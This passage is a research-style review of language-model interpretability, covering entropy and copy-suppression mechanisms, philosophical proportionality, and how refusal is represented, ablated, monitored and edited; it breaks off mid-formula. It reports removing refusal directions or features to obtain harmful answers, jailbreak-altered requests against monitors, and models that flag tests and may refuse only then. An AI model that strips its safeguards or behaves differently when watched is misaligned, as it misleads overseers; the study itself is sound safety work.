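The evidence for suppression neurons comes from weights and recorded activity, not ablation. A neuron's weights are unusually informative in the last layer, where only normalisation and the unembedding follow. In earlier layers, later components may also respond to the neuron. Even for the neuron's direct effect, the usual estimate is approximate because it holds the normalisation's scaling factor fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this estimate on attention heads in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't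 Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and found that its average error was 49 percent of the average size of the true direct effect.

If a neuron lowers every score in its set by 1, it divides the odds of the set by $e$, so a probability of 50 percent falls to 27 percent. An ablation could test this prediction by replacing the neuron's activity with its value on unrelated text, which should reverse the change.

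### Scaling every score at once

Gurnee and colleagues coined the term "entropy neuron" after finding one in GPT-2 medium. It had the 15th-largest weight norm of any neuron, but its direct effect varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. Training penalises large weights, so these should have shrunk if the neuron had almost no effect. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that it acts through the final layer normalisation.

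Normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor that grows with its length. Suppose that the final state consists of a part $r$ that the unembedding reads and a perpendicular part $n$ that it ignores. Leaving out constants and the subtraction of the mean, the score of token $t$ is

$$z_t = \frac{u_t^\top r}{\sqrt{\lVert r \rVert^2 + \lVert n \rVert^2}},$$

where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. Increasing $n$ shrinks every score by the same proportion. If $n$ starts at zero and grows to 1.73 times the length of $r$, the whole state doubles in length and every score halves.

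Entropy measures how spread out the resulting probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give an entropy of 0.44 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Halving them to 2, 1 and 0 keeps the ranking but raises the entropy to 0.83, not far below the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. The effect on the model's loss, $-\ln p$ for the correct token, depends on which token is correct:

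| Correct token | Loss with scores 4, 2, 0 | Loss with scores 2, 1, 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.143 | 0.408 | +0.265 |
| Second | 2.143 | 1.408 | −0.735 |
| Third | 4.143 | 2.408 | −1.735 |

Flattening raises the loss slightly when the model's top token is correct and lowers it much more when that token is wrong. If the correct token is always one of the top two, flattening lowers the average loss when the top token is correct less than 73.5 percent of the time. The original scores gave that token a probability of 87 percent, so flattening lowers the average loss only if the model is overconfident, and otherwise raises it.

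Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, identified the part of the residual stream that plays the role of $n$. They ranked its directions by how strongly the unembedding responds to them. In GPT-2 Small, the response drops almost to zero for about the last dozen of the 768 directions. If the columns of $V_0$ are these directions, the fraction of a neuron's output that lies among them is

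$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^\top w_{\text{out}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}.$$

All six of the entropy neurons they had selected wrote almost entirely in these directions.

### Total and direct effects

Weights show that a neuron *could* act through normalisation. To check whether it does, Stolfo and colleagues compared two effects. The *total effect* is the average size of the change in loss when an experimenter sets the neuron to its mean activity. The *direct effect* is the same average when the experimenter also holds the scaling factor at its original value. Let $x$ be the final state, $x^{-i}$ the state after ablating neuron $i$, $s$ the scaling factor and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Then

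$$\text{TE}_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{x}{s(x)}\right) - \mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{x^{-i}}{s(x^{-i})}\right)\right|, \qquad \text{DE}_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{x}{s(x)}\right) - \mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{x^{-i}}{s(x)}\right)\right|.$$

In the three-token example, removing $n$ and letting the scaling factor change returns the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0. If the scaling factor is frozen, removing $n$ leaves the scores at 2, 1 and 0, so the direct effect is zero.

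Stolfo and colleagues measured the neurons' total and direct effects on 25,600 tokens of web text. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the six entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect. The researchers had chosen the six by their weights alone, so this was an independent test. It supports the claim that the scaling factor mediates most of these neurons' effect on the output.

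The share of an entropy neuron's effect that passes through normalisation varies between models. Stolfo and colleagues measure it as $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$, where DE is the direct effect and TE is the total effect. It was about 80 percent in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. The measure can fall outside the range of 0 to 100 percent when the two routes have opposite effects. If the direct route raises the loss by 3 and scaling lowers it by 2, the total effect is 1 and the formula gives −200 percent. One possible reason for the variation between models is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. In a comparison of two versions of a small Pythia model, the one trained with dropout had more directions that the unembedding nearly ignores.

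Baroni and colleagues removed the route by replacing the scaling factors in GPT-2 models with constants, one at a time, and fine-tuning the models as they went. The entropy neurons became inactive, which fits the proposed mechanism. On a filtered test set, the modified models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model, so GPT-2 can predict text nearly as well without regulating its confidence in this way. But fine-tuning also changes the rest of the model, which may have developed a substitute.

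### Does the model regulate its confidence this way?

Gurnee and colleagues fixed an entropy neuron's activity at a series of values. Higher values increased the scaling factor and the average entropy but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. Doing the same to 20 random neurons did not produce this pattern. They caution that this does not necessarily show that the model uses the neuron to regulate uncertainty in general, and they found that increasing its activity sometimes lowered the entropy. The experiment supports a control claim but does not show what the neuron does at its ordinary values.

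Stolfo and colleagues come closer to answering this, because their ablations remove activity that the model itself produced. When one neuron in GPT-2 Small exceeded its average activity, they reset it to that average. They found that when the model is right, the neuron normally raises the loss slightly, and when the model is confidently wrong, it prevents large losses. In one example, the model wrongly expected "Mes" to continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron reduced the loss from this mistake.

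The researchers also looked for what activates the neuron. They repeated a 100-token passage, which makes the second copy easy to predict, and four of the six neurons changed their activity substantially. Resetting the strongest neuron to its average activity in the first copy lowered the entropy by up to 70 percent. They then ablated induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, by forcing their attention onto the first token. Ablating one head reduced that neuron's activity considerably, and ablating two more brought it close to its level in the first copy. They used random heads from the same layers as a baseline.

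This evidence connects a cause of the neuron's activity to its effect on the output, which goes well beyond the evidence for suppression neurons. Testing the full chain still requires an experiment that intervenes on both the induction heads and the entropy neuron. Ablating the induction heads alone removes a confident prediction, which should raise entropy, but it also reduces the neuron's activity, which should lower entropy. Repeating the ablation with the neuron held at its normal value would separate these two effects.

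Exact repetition is also a special case. *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that the validation covered only synthetic repeats and short natural ones of a fixed length. It leaves open whether the mechanism also operates when a model must reconcile a retrieved document with what it learned in training. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) likewise says only that preliminary findings suggest entropy neurons may regulate copying from the context. None of these studies states a rule that predicts how active the neuron will be on a new text, which an implementation claim would require.

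### Neurons that follow word frequency

Stolfo and colleagues discovered a second way to change confidence. A *token-frequency neuron* raises or lowers each token's score roughly in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs. If $f_t$ is the frequency of token $t$, the direction it acts along is

$$v_t = \ln f_t - \overline{\ln f},$$

where the bar denotes the average over the vocabulary. In Pythia 410M, whose training data is public, the output tends to be closer to these frequencies when the model is less certain.

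To isolate the effect of this direction, the researchers ablated a neuron and then restored the original component of the scores along $v$. For five selected neurons, this greatly reduced the ablation's effect on the loss. This ablation evidence is weaker than the corresponding result for entropy neurons, because the researchers chose these five partly by how much of their effect depended on $v$. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

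One of the neurons lowers the scores of common tokens, yet it brings the output closer to the token frequencies in ordinary text. Suppose three tokens make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of a text, but the model gives them probabilities of 78, 20 and 2 percent. Subtracting each token's log frequency from its score changes the probabilities to about 60, 30 and 10 percent and raises the entropy from 0.59 to about 0.9 nats. Stolfo and colleagues think that Pythia, too, overpredicts common tokens on average. To tell from the sign of a neuron's weights whether it makes a model more or less confident, one must therefore also know what the model would predict without it.

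### A rule for one attention head

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) proposes the most explicit rule in this family, for attention head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Under this rule, when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and suppresses that token. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict another "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. Unlike a suppression neuron, which always acts on the same set of tokens, this head suppresses different tokens depending on the text.

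The head's weights fit the rule. For 84.7 percent of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's score is among the ten that fall the most. For 95.7 percent, predicting the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other. Both figures come from idealised inputs. In ordinary text, a token that the head attended to strongly was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2 percent of cases.

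McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does that falls outside the rule. They kept its output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered each of those tokens' own scores. They measured the change in the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If $\bar{D}_{\text{rule}}$ is the average divergence from the normal output after this operation, and $\bar{D}_{\text{abl}}$ is the average after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect, the share explained is

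$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{rule}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{abl}}}.$$

The result was 76.9 percent, which the researchers describe as the share of the head's behaviour that copy suppression explains. Other tests gave different answers:

| Test | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Keep only what the rule allows, measured by KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Same, measured by the average change in loss | 82% |
| Same, measured by the average size of the change in loss | 45% |
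| Recompute attention from the predicted token alone, measured by KL divergence | 25% |
| Same, with related words included and corrections fitted for every token | 61% |

The 82 and 45 percent figures differ because gains and losses cancel in the first average but not in the second. This cancellation is substantial because the head worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them. KL divergence is also insensitive to changes in tokens that were already very unlikely, and the rule leaves out most such tokens by design.

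The fourth test is more demanding than the main test, which retains the head's actual attention to the tokens it keeps. In the main test, the rule therefore determines which tokens count, but not how strongly the head attends to them. When the researchers recomputed the attention using only the predicted token's direction, the rule explained just 25 percent. Adding related words, together with a scale and an offset for each token, raised this to 61 percent on text they had not used for fitting. But those corrections add about 100,000 numbers, which makes the explanation much less simple in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms.

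As a baseline for the 76.9 percent figure, McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to the other heads in the last three layers. None scored higher than this head, but many scored above 50 percent, so much of the score does not depend on copy suppression being this head's particular role.

Even so, this claim comes closest to an implementation claim. It describes what the head responds to and what it does in response, and the researchers tested it across ordinary text instead of on one narrow task. They acknowledge that the claim does not predict exactly when or how strongly the head acts. They found heads with a similar attention pattern in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia, but did not work out the mechanism there.

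McDougall and colleagues also found that the copy suppression head's direct effect makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. They say this may be a by-product of suppressing copies. Copy suppression also contributes to self-repair, because ablating the heads that copy a name leaves less for this head to suppress.

### Chat models and refusal

Most of these experiments used models without chat training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama and Mistral base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with versions trained to follow instructions. They identified entropy neurons in each model's last layer by taking the quarter of neurons with the largest weight norms and selecting the ten whose direct effects varied least between tokens. Base and trained versions shared eight to ten of these neurons. Du and colleagues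 conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain why the two versions differ in confidence.

Their evidence does not support such a strong conclusion, because they compared the neurons' weights but did not ablate any neurons. A neuron with unchanged output weights can still have a larger effect if training makes it more active. A direct test would compare the neuron's activity in the two versions and how much ablating it changes the entropy in each.

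The same study found that the refusal direction does change between the base and instruction-trained models. In the instruction-trained Llama 3.1, removing the model's own refusal direction lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 98 to 1 percent, while removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95 percent. But Du and colleagues examined refusal and entropy neurons separately and did not test whether one affects the other. Gurnee, Stolfo, McDougall and their colleagues did not test this either, and they worked mainly with GPT-2, which had no refusal training, so their results are not evidence about refusal.

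Entropy neurons may be linked to refusal in a way that could mislead researchers who measure refusal by the first token. Suppose "Sorry" has a score of 4 on a harmful request and "Sure" has a score of 0. If we consider only these two openings, an entropy neuron that halves all scores reduces the log-odds of refusing from 4 to 2 and the probability of "Sorry" from 98 to 88 percent. The neuron appears to remove half of the refusal signal, but "Sorry" is still more likely than "Sure", and the neuron need not respond to harm at all.

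Researchers could tell the difference by testing harmless requests. If the log-odds of refusal are −4 on those requests, the same neuron moves them to −2, so it weakens the model's preference whether that preference is to refuse or to comply. A component that specifically opposes refusal should lower the log-odds on both harmful and harmless requests. Researchers could also repeat the ablation with the scaling factor frozen, as Stolfo and colleagues did, and see how much of the effect remains. For a suppression neuron that acts on "Sorry", they would need to judge complete answers, since the model might still refuse by starting with "I cannot".

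## Should refusal be explained by neurons, features, directions or circuits?

A neuron that lowers the score of "Sorry" may change how a refusal begins without changing whether the model refuses. It would then help explain the opening word but not the refusal. Philosophers discuss this kind of mismatch in terms of *proportionality*, the idea that a cause should include what mattered to the effect and omit what did not. Proportionality is one way to choose between neurons, features, directions and circuits, though philosophers disagree about how much it can settle.

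### A pigeon that pecks at red

In an example Stephen Yablo published in 1992, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at anything red. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo says that she pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet, since any other red would have had the same effect. "Because it was coloured" is too general an explanation, since she ignores blue targets.

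Yablo held that the scarlet claim is false in this case. Woodward disagrees in *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021), where he accepts a counterexample from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose a rule gives $Y = 6$ both when $X = 3$ and when $X = 22$. If $X$ is 3, then $X = 3$ caused $Y = 6$, even though 22 would have given the same result. Woodward therefore treats proportionality as a matter of degree, not a condition for truth. On his view, the claim about colour is false because it asserts a dependence that does not exist, while the claim about scarlet is true but omits that Sophie would also have pecked at other reds. Similarly, "the model refused because the request was about pipe bombs" may be true but omit that the model would also have refused requests about other weapons.

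An earlier version of Woodward's condition required different values of the cause to go with different values of the effect. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that this requirement cannot favour red over scarlet. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan meets it as well as one whose values are red and not-red, because Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan.

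Experiments on refusal often use a variable of this kind. A researcher who swaps activity between a question about weapons and one about gardening is comparing two very specific values. If the model refuses with one value and answers with the other, the matching condition holds whether the researcher swapped a neuron, a head or a whole layer. A single pair of prompts therefore gives no reason to prefer any of these levels.

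Franklin-Hall shows that requiring a cause's values to cover every way the effect might come about favours causes that are too broad. The requirement favours red over scarlet, but Sophie might also peck if someone offered her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum, so the best cause would be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation". Preferring relationships that hold in many background conditions doesn't help, because we can write the necessary conditions into the variable as well. Similarly, if we defined a "gate" as any internal state that leads to a refusal, it would explain almost nothing even though it would predict every refusal.

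### Too fine or too coarse

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, accepts that the scarlet–cyan example defeats his earlier condition. His new version takes into account what a claim leaves out, and the scarlet–cyan claim leaves out every other colour. On the long "or" list, the review *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes Woodward's proposal that a variable should be something a single intervention can set. Causes that work through distinct pathways and can vary independently should be separate variables, so food and red targets should not be combined into one.

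Other philosophers would allow only "natural" properties, or would favour variables that group similar states. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues that interventionism already favours moderately abstract explanations, because they balance specificity and generality. According to the review, Woodward's proposal needs exact criteria for what counts as one intervention or one pathway. These are easier to give for a neural network than for a pigeon, because the network's architecture fixes which parts can affect which. Allowing only linear alignment maps also helps, since a linear map cannot group arbitrary states.

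This debate suggests a test for explanations of refusal. Let $h$ be the network's state at some point, $X(h)$ the variable a researcher proposes, $Y$ the response and $B$ the background circumstances. The variable is *too coarse* if it merges states that lead to different responses:

$$X(h) = X(h') \quad\text{but}\quad Y_{\text{do}(h),\,B} \neq Y_{\text{do}(h'),\,B} \quad\text{for some } B.$$

It is *too fine* if the difference between two of its values never matters:

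$$x \neq x' \quad\text{but}\quad Y_{\text{do}(x),\,B} = Y_{\text{do}(x'),\,B} \quad\text{for every } B.$$

Nobody can test a variable against every background, so it can only pass provisionally. Choosing too fine a variable is less serious than choosing one that is too coarse, because the first adds unnecessary detail while the second leaves the model's behaviour undetermined. The review notes that in Woodward's later work proportionality permits coarse variables but does not require them.

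### Neurons and directions

Franklin-Hall distinguishes variables that describe one thing in more or less detail, such as scarlet and red, from variables that can vary independently, such as the state of the road and the mood of the driver in a car crash. The full state of a layer and that state's position along the refusal direction differ only in how much detail they give, but a single neuron is not a more detailed description of a direction.

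The two-neuron network used earlier to explain rotations illustrates this. Its first neuron depends on the gate value minus a language value (1 for French), so it is 0 both for a harmless English request and for a French request that the network refuses. This makes the neuron too coarse a summary of the network's state. The pair of neurons is too fine, because it distinguishes refused English requests from refused French ones. The rotated coordinate that holds only the gate value avoids both problems.

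Trained networks have the same difficulty. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) observes that interpreting single neurons has never worked reliably as a general strategy, because of polysemanticity. Some researchers still report neurons that mediate safety behaviour. Showing that such neurons are the right unit would require measuring selectivity as well as effect. Canesse and colleagues' harmless prompts would suit this test because they resemble the harmful ones. If ablating the neurons also changes the answers to the harmless prompts, the neurons carry something besides the reason for refusing.

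A refusal direction can fail the test by being too specific or too coarse. Many vectors in a cone have similar effects, so naming one of them is like the claim about scarlet, which was true but left out the alternatives. The position along a direction may be too coarse. In Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's experiments, restoring this one coordinate recovered most of the lost refusal score, but for sycophancy the rest of the state mattered more, so there the coordinate alone does not distinguish states that lead to different answers.

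### Features that become active when others are removed

Sparse-autoencoder features should in principle be better units than neurons, because training encourages each one to respond to a single concept. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) tested 861 harmful prompts on Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT. For each prompt, they searched for a small set of features whose ablation would turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Together, the sets contained 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Ablating them produced harmful answers to 33 percent of the prompts in Gemma and 70 percent in Llama, compared with about 0.5 percent and 8 percent without ablation.

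Some of these features concerned harm or violence, but most had labels related to programming or punctuation. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the texts used to label the features may have been unsuitable, or that the features may encode general grammar. In either case, a feature's label does not reliably indicate its role in refusal.

The researchers then checked whether the features were active on the prompts where they seemed to matter. In ordinary runs, 1,656 of the Gemma features and 77 of the Llama features were inactive. Leaving these out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts with harmful answers from about 284 to 103 in Gemma and from about 603 to 372 in Llama. Setting a feature to zero has no effect if it would have been zero anyway, so these features must have become active once the others were ablated, and some of them then supported refusal.

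This is the feature-level counterpart of self-repair in attention heads. It is less clear whether the model has a separate backup mechanism, because ablation alters the state that later autoencoders receive. What remains of a single refusal signal might therefore activate a different feature from the usual one. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could check whether the newly active features write in the same direction as the ones they replace.

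Redundancy also creates a problem for proportionality. In the review's example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, but Billy would have thrown one if she had not. The window breaks whether or not Suzy throws, so her throw seems to make no difference. By the same reasoning, a refusal feature with a backup would count as too fine-grained, because the model refuses whether the feature is on or off. Holding the backup at its ordinary value solves this problem, as it does for backup heads.

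If both features are active in the ordinary run, holding one fixed does not help. A better variable would be whether *at least one* of the features is active. This variable is a short version of Franklin-Hall's "or" list, but here it is justified if both features feed the same later component.

### Would another dictionary contain the same features?

A claim about a feature also depends on the autoencoder that supplied it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. If $e_i$ is the vector that feature $i$ writes, its reappearance rate across the $N = 95$ other autoencoders is

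$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i,\, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many appeared in nearly every autoencoder, and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

Removing the unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active only about 40 percent as often. Explanations of unstable features mentioned fragments of words far more often, while stable features tended to correspond to phrases and meanings. The unstable features still had some structure, since together they covered much the same subspace in every autoencoder, which suggests that each training run divided that subspace differently. If refusal depended on such a subspace, a claim about the subspace could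 be reproducible even if claims about its individual features were not.

The amount of training data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared smaller runs with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict one-to-one match rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 29 percent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with much less data. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that another dictionary would contain the same refusal features. (The matching rule is stricter than Gerasimov and colleagues', so 29 percent is not comparable with their 0.75.)

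Even a feature that matches a real concept may have no causal effect. Bal tested this in a toy model whose true concepts were known, and counted a concept as recovered if some feature's vector had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 recovered features were *causally inert*, meaning they were never active when the concept was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. A test of GPT-2 Small found 1 inert feature among 7, but seven features are too few for a reliable estimate.

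Some of these cases arise because the comparison ignores sign. Suppose a network stores compliance along $v$ and refusal along $-v$, and the dictionary has one feature with activation $\max(0,\, v^\top h)$. The feature's vector differs from the refusal direction only in sign, so refusal counts as recovered. But the feature is zero on every refusal, so ablating it there does nothing. Subtracting $v$ from the state would still push the model towards refusing. Steering successfully with a feature's vector is therefore no evidence that the feature carries refusal in ordinary runs.

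### Two kinds of refusal with different wording

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* uses features and directions together. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, it compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?". The directions that separated each kind from ordinary questions at layer 20 were about 75 degrees apart. The researchers then ablated the 250 features most closely associated with each direction:

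| Features ablated at layer 20 | Harmful requests refused | Questions about itself refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random features had no effect, and the model answered ordinary questions throughout. The drop to 35 percent comes from a classifier that detects typical refusal phrases. The change was much smaller when a judge model graded the answers. The ablation mostly changed the form of the refusal, as outright refusals fell from 65 to 40 percent, evasive answers rose from 35 to 50 percent, and only 10 percent of answers were neither.

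The effects also varied with depth. On a 0-to-5 compliance scale, ablating the harmful-content features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. Ablating the self-reference features raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20 at the same layers. The researchers take these different patterns as evidence for two distinct circuits rather than two detectors feeding one shared refusal stage.

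That conclusion is doubtful, because the overlap at layer 31 (a rise of 0.65 in compliance with questions about the model) is what we would expect from a shared late stage. Two detectors could equally well form at different depths and then feed into that stage. Each category also had only 10 to 20 test prompts, and the confidence interval for the self-reference effect at layer 20 includes zero.

The evidence about wording is stronger. The researchers asked the model ten questions about itself and added the average difference between harmful and ordinary requests to its state. The model still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but words and phrases from a list about harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors, the rate was 1.13 to 2.16. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect, raising phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens on harmful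 requests. The list about harm included "I cannot provide", so some of the increase in its words and phrases may reflect firmer refusals rather than more talk of danger.

### The level depends on the question

No level is right for every question about refusal, because the same edit can change the wording of a refusal and leave the refusal in place. Suppose a model has an internal signal with four values: none, self-reference, weapons and fraud. When the value is none, the model answers. For the other three values, it replies, respectively, that it is only a language model, that it cannot help with weapons, or that it cannot help with fraud. The table applies the test to this signal and to two coarser versions of it.

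| What we want to explain | Is any signal on? | Self-reference, harm or none? | All four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refuses | Fits | Too fine | Too fine |
| Whether it objects to harm or cites its own nature | Too coarse | Fits | Too fine |
| Which harm it objects to | Too coarse | Too coarse | Fits |

If a study sorts answers only into refusals and non-refusals, its results will favour an explanation by a single direction, even if the model distinguishes several reasons for refusing. Studies that examine wording or categories of harm will favour features instead. Both explanations may be correct. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a common core and separate style features, which is consistent with this.

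### Can several levels be right together?

Sophie's target was both scarlet and red, and one can cite either colour as an explanation without contradiction. In the same way, a model might refuse because certain features were active and also because its state lay far along the refusal direction. By Woodward's *conditional irrelevance* criterion, the coarser account is enough if, once its variable is fixed, changes in the finer details make no difference to the outcome. *Autonomy generalised* adds that this can hold for some details and not others. For example, once the refusal coordinate is fixed, the category of harm might no longer affect whether the model refuses, while the features still affect its choice of words.

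A circuit can explain how the coordinate along a direction got its value. Franklin-Hall argues that interventionists must always prefer such a mechanism to a summary of its overall effect, because describing the mechanism lets them answer more what-if questions. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023) also measures explanatory power by the range of such questions an explanation can answer. But Woodward requires an explanation to display its answers, not just make them derivable in principle. A list of the thousands of connections in Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's combined circuit displays very few of these answers until someone explains what the connections compute.

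Even if we accept explanations at several levels, a claim at any of those levels can still be false. For example, if two states have the same refusal coordinate but only one leads to a refusal, the coordinate does not determine whether the model refuses, though it may still be useful for steering.

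## How strong an explanation do safety uses of refusal research need?

A refusal coordinate can be reliable enough for one purpose but useless for another. Engineers and auditors might use refusal research in four main ways, each of which depends on a different question. The table pairs each use with the weakest claim that would support it. The field has no agreed standard for these pairings, so each one needs an argument.

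| Use | Question | Least that the evidence must support |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring requests | Is this request harmful, however the user words it? | Reliable prediction |
| Editing refusal | If we change this component, what else will change? | A control claim, with side effects measured |
| Auditing safety training | Would the model behave as intended on requests nobody tried, and after more training? | A generalisation claim |
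| Supporting a safety case | Could the system cause unacceptable harm where people will use it? | A generalisation claim, plus evidence about the other safeguards |

### Monitoring requests

A monitor for harmful requests can rely on a signal that doesn't cause the model to refuse, just as sailors can rely on a barometer that doesn't cause storms. Researchers don't need to explain the refusal as long as the monitor stays accurate. But people who want harmful answers disguise their requests, which can make the monitor inaccurate, so researchers have to test it on kinds of request that were absent from its training.

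Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, built and tested a monitor of this kind. To decide which activations the monitor should read, they copied activations from harmful prompts into matched harmless ones, using 40 pairs. Activations from the middle layers, just after the harmful word, were most likely to cause a refusal, while those from the end of the prompt had a weaker effect. They then trained a small network to read a band of layers at every token, using about 5,500 prompts and leaving out any marked as attempts to get around refusal. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set of mostly harmless requests that look harmful.

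In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the monitor caught 98 to 99 percent of plain harmful requests and 85 to 100 percent of requests altered to get past refusal. A linear probe did nearly as well on the plain requests (93 to 99 percent) but caught 32 to 99 percent of the altered ones.

This success is weak evidence for Hu and colleagues' account of refusal as a signal that develops across layers and tokens, though they believe it confirms that account. In Llama, a simplified monitor that examined each layer and token separately still caught 80 to 99 percent of the altered requests, so most of the performance doesn't depend on the pattern across tokens. The monitor may also be detecting that the model has recognised harm, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from refusing. These doubts about the account don't make the monitor less effective.

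The false alarms matter more. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 98 percent of harmful requests and flags 10 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 98 harmful and 9,990 harmless ones, so about one flag in 100 is correct. Ordinary requests are easier to classify than those in XSTest, but even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, only about one flag in 11 would be correct. Such a monitor can select requests for closer review but should not block them by itself. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI uses probes on its models' activations as a first screen and accepts some false alarms.

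A monitor that detects sensitive content does not predict whether the model will refuse. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), the companion to the gate study and the source of the earlier four-model comparison, gives two more examples. Probes detected political content in Yi-1.5-9B with high accuracy, yet the model refused none of the political questions in English and 6.2 percent in Chinese. A probe classified GLM-Z1's activations perfectly on categories held out from training, yet the model answered all 32 English questions accurately and refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. Frank concludes that Yi detects political content but that this does not affect its behaviour. This conclusion has less support than the finding that Yi seldom refuses, because Frank left Yi out of the main results over data quality, and the comparison of slanted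 answers does not include it.

### Editing refusal

An engineer who edits a model to reduce refusals needs to know whether the edit works and what else it changes. Frank's experiments on political censorship show that counting refusals alone can miss factual errors. Frank subtracted a direction for political sensitivity from Qwen3-8B's activations and classified 96 of the resulting answers. None was a refusal, but only 1 percent were accurate. In 39 percent, the model described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and in another 20 percent it gave the wrong date.

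Frank attributes this to Qwen3-8B storing historical facts and the policy of censoring them along the same direction. The strength of the edit may also have contributed, because Frank subtracted 2 to 20 times the component along that direction, enough to reverse it. In three other models, the edit never produced a wrong event, but accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32.

Researchers have to measure side effects again for each model. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's direction to GLM-4-9B, refusals fell from 5 out of 48 to 4, and the direction was almost perpendicular to GLM's own.

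### Evaluation awareness and refusal

Some edits meant to change something else also affect refusal. A reasoning model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that a request looks like a test. Researchers call this *verbalised evaluation awareness*, and it worries them because a model that refuses during tests might not refuse in ordinary use. One response is to suppress the awareness and see whether the model still refuses, but this works only if the edit doesn't also act on refusal directly.

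Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They ranked neurons by the difference between their activity in sentences that mentioned a test and their activity in the rest of the same chains of thought. They then held the top-ranked neurons at their average activity from the sentences that did not mention a test. Fixing 5,000 neurons this way reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from between 12.6 and 51.8 percent, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4 percent. Fixing random neurons had little effect.

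Refusals also fell in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, even on questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the edit. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while holding random neurons fixed lowered it to 54.5 percent. The drop on these questions therefore can't be explained by the model no longer writing that it was being tested.

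A second version of the edit left refusal's own signal alone. Let $o$ be a feed-forward layer's normal output, $\Delta$ the change that the edit makes to it, and $\hat{r}$ a refusal direction of length 1. The modified output is

$$u = o + \Delta - (\hat{r}^\top \Delta)\,\hat{r},$$

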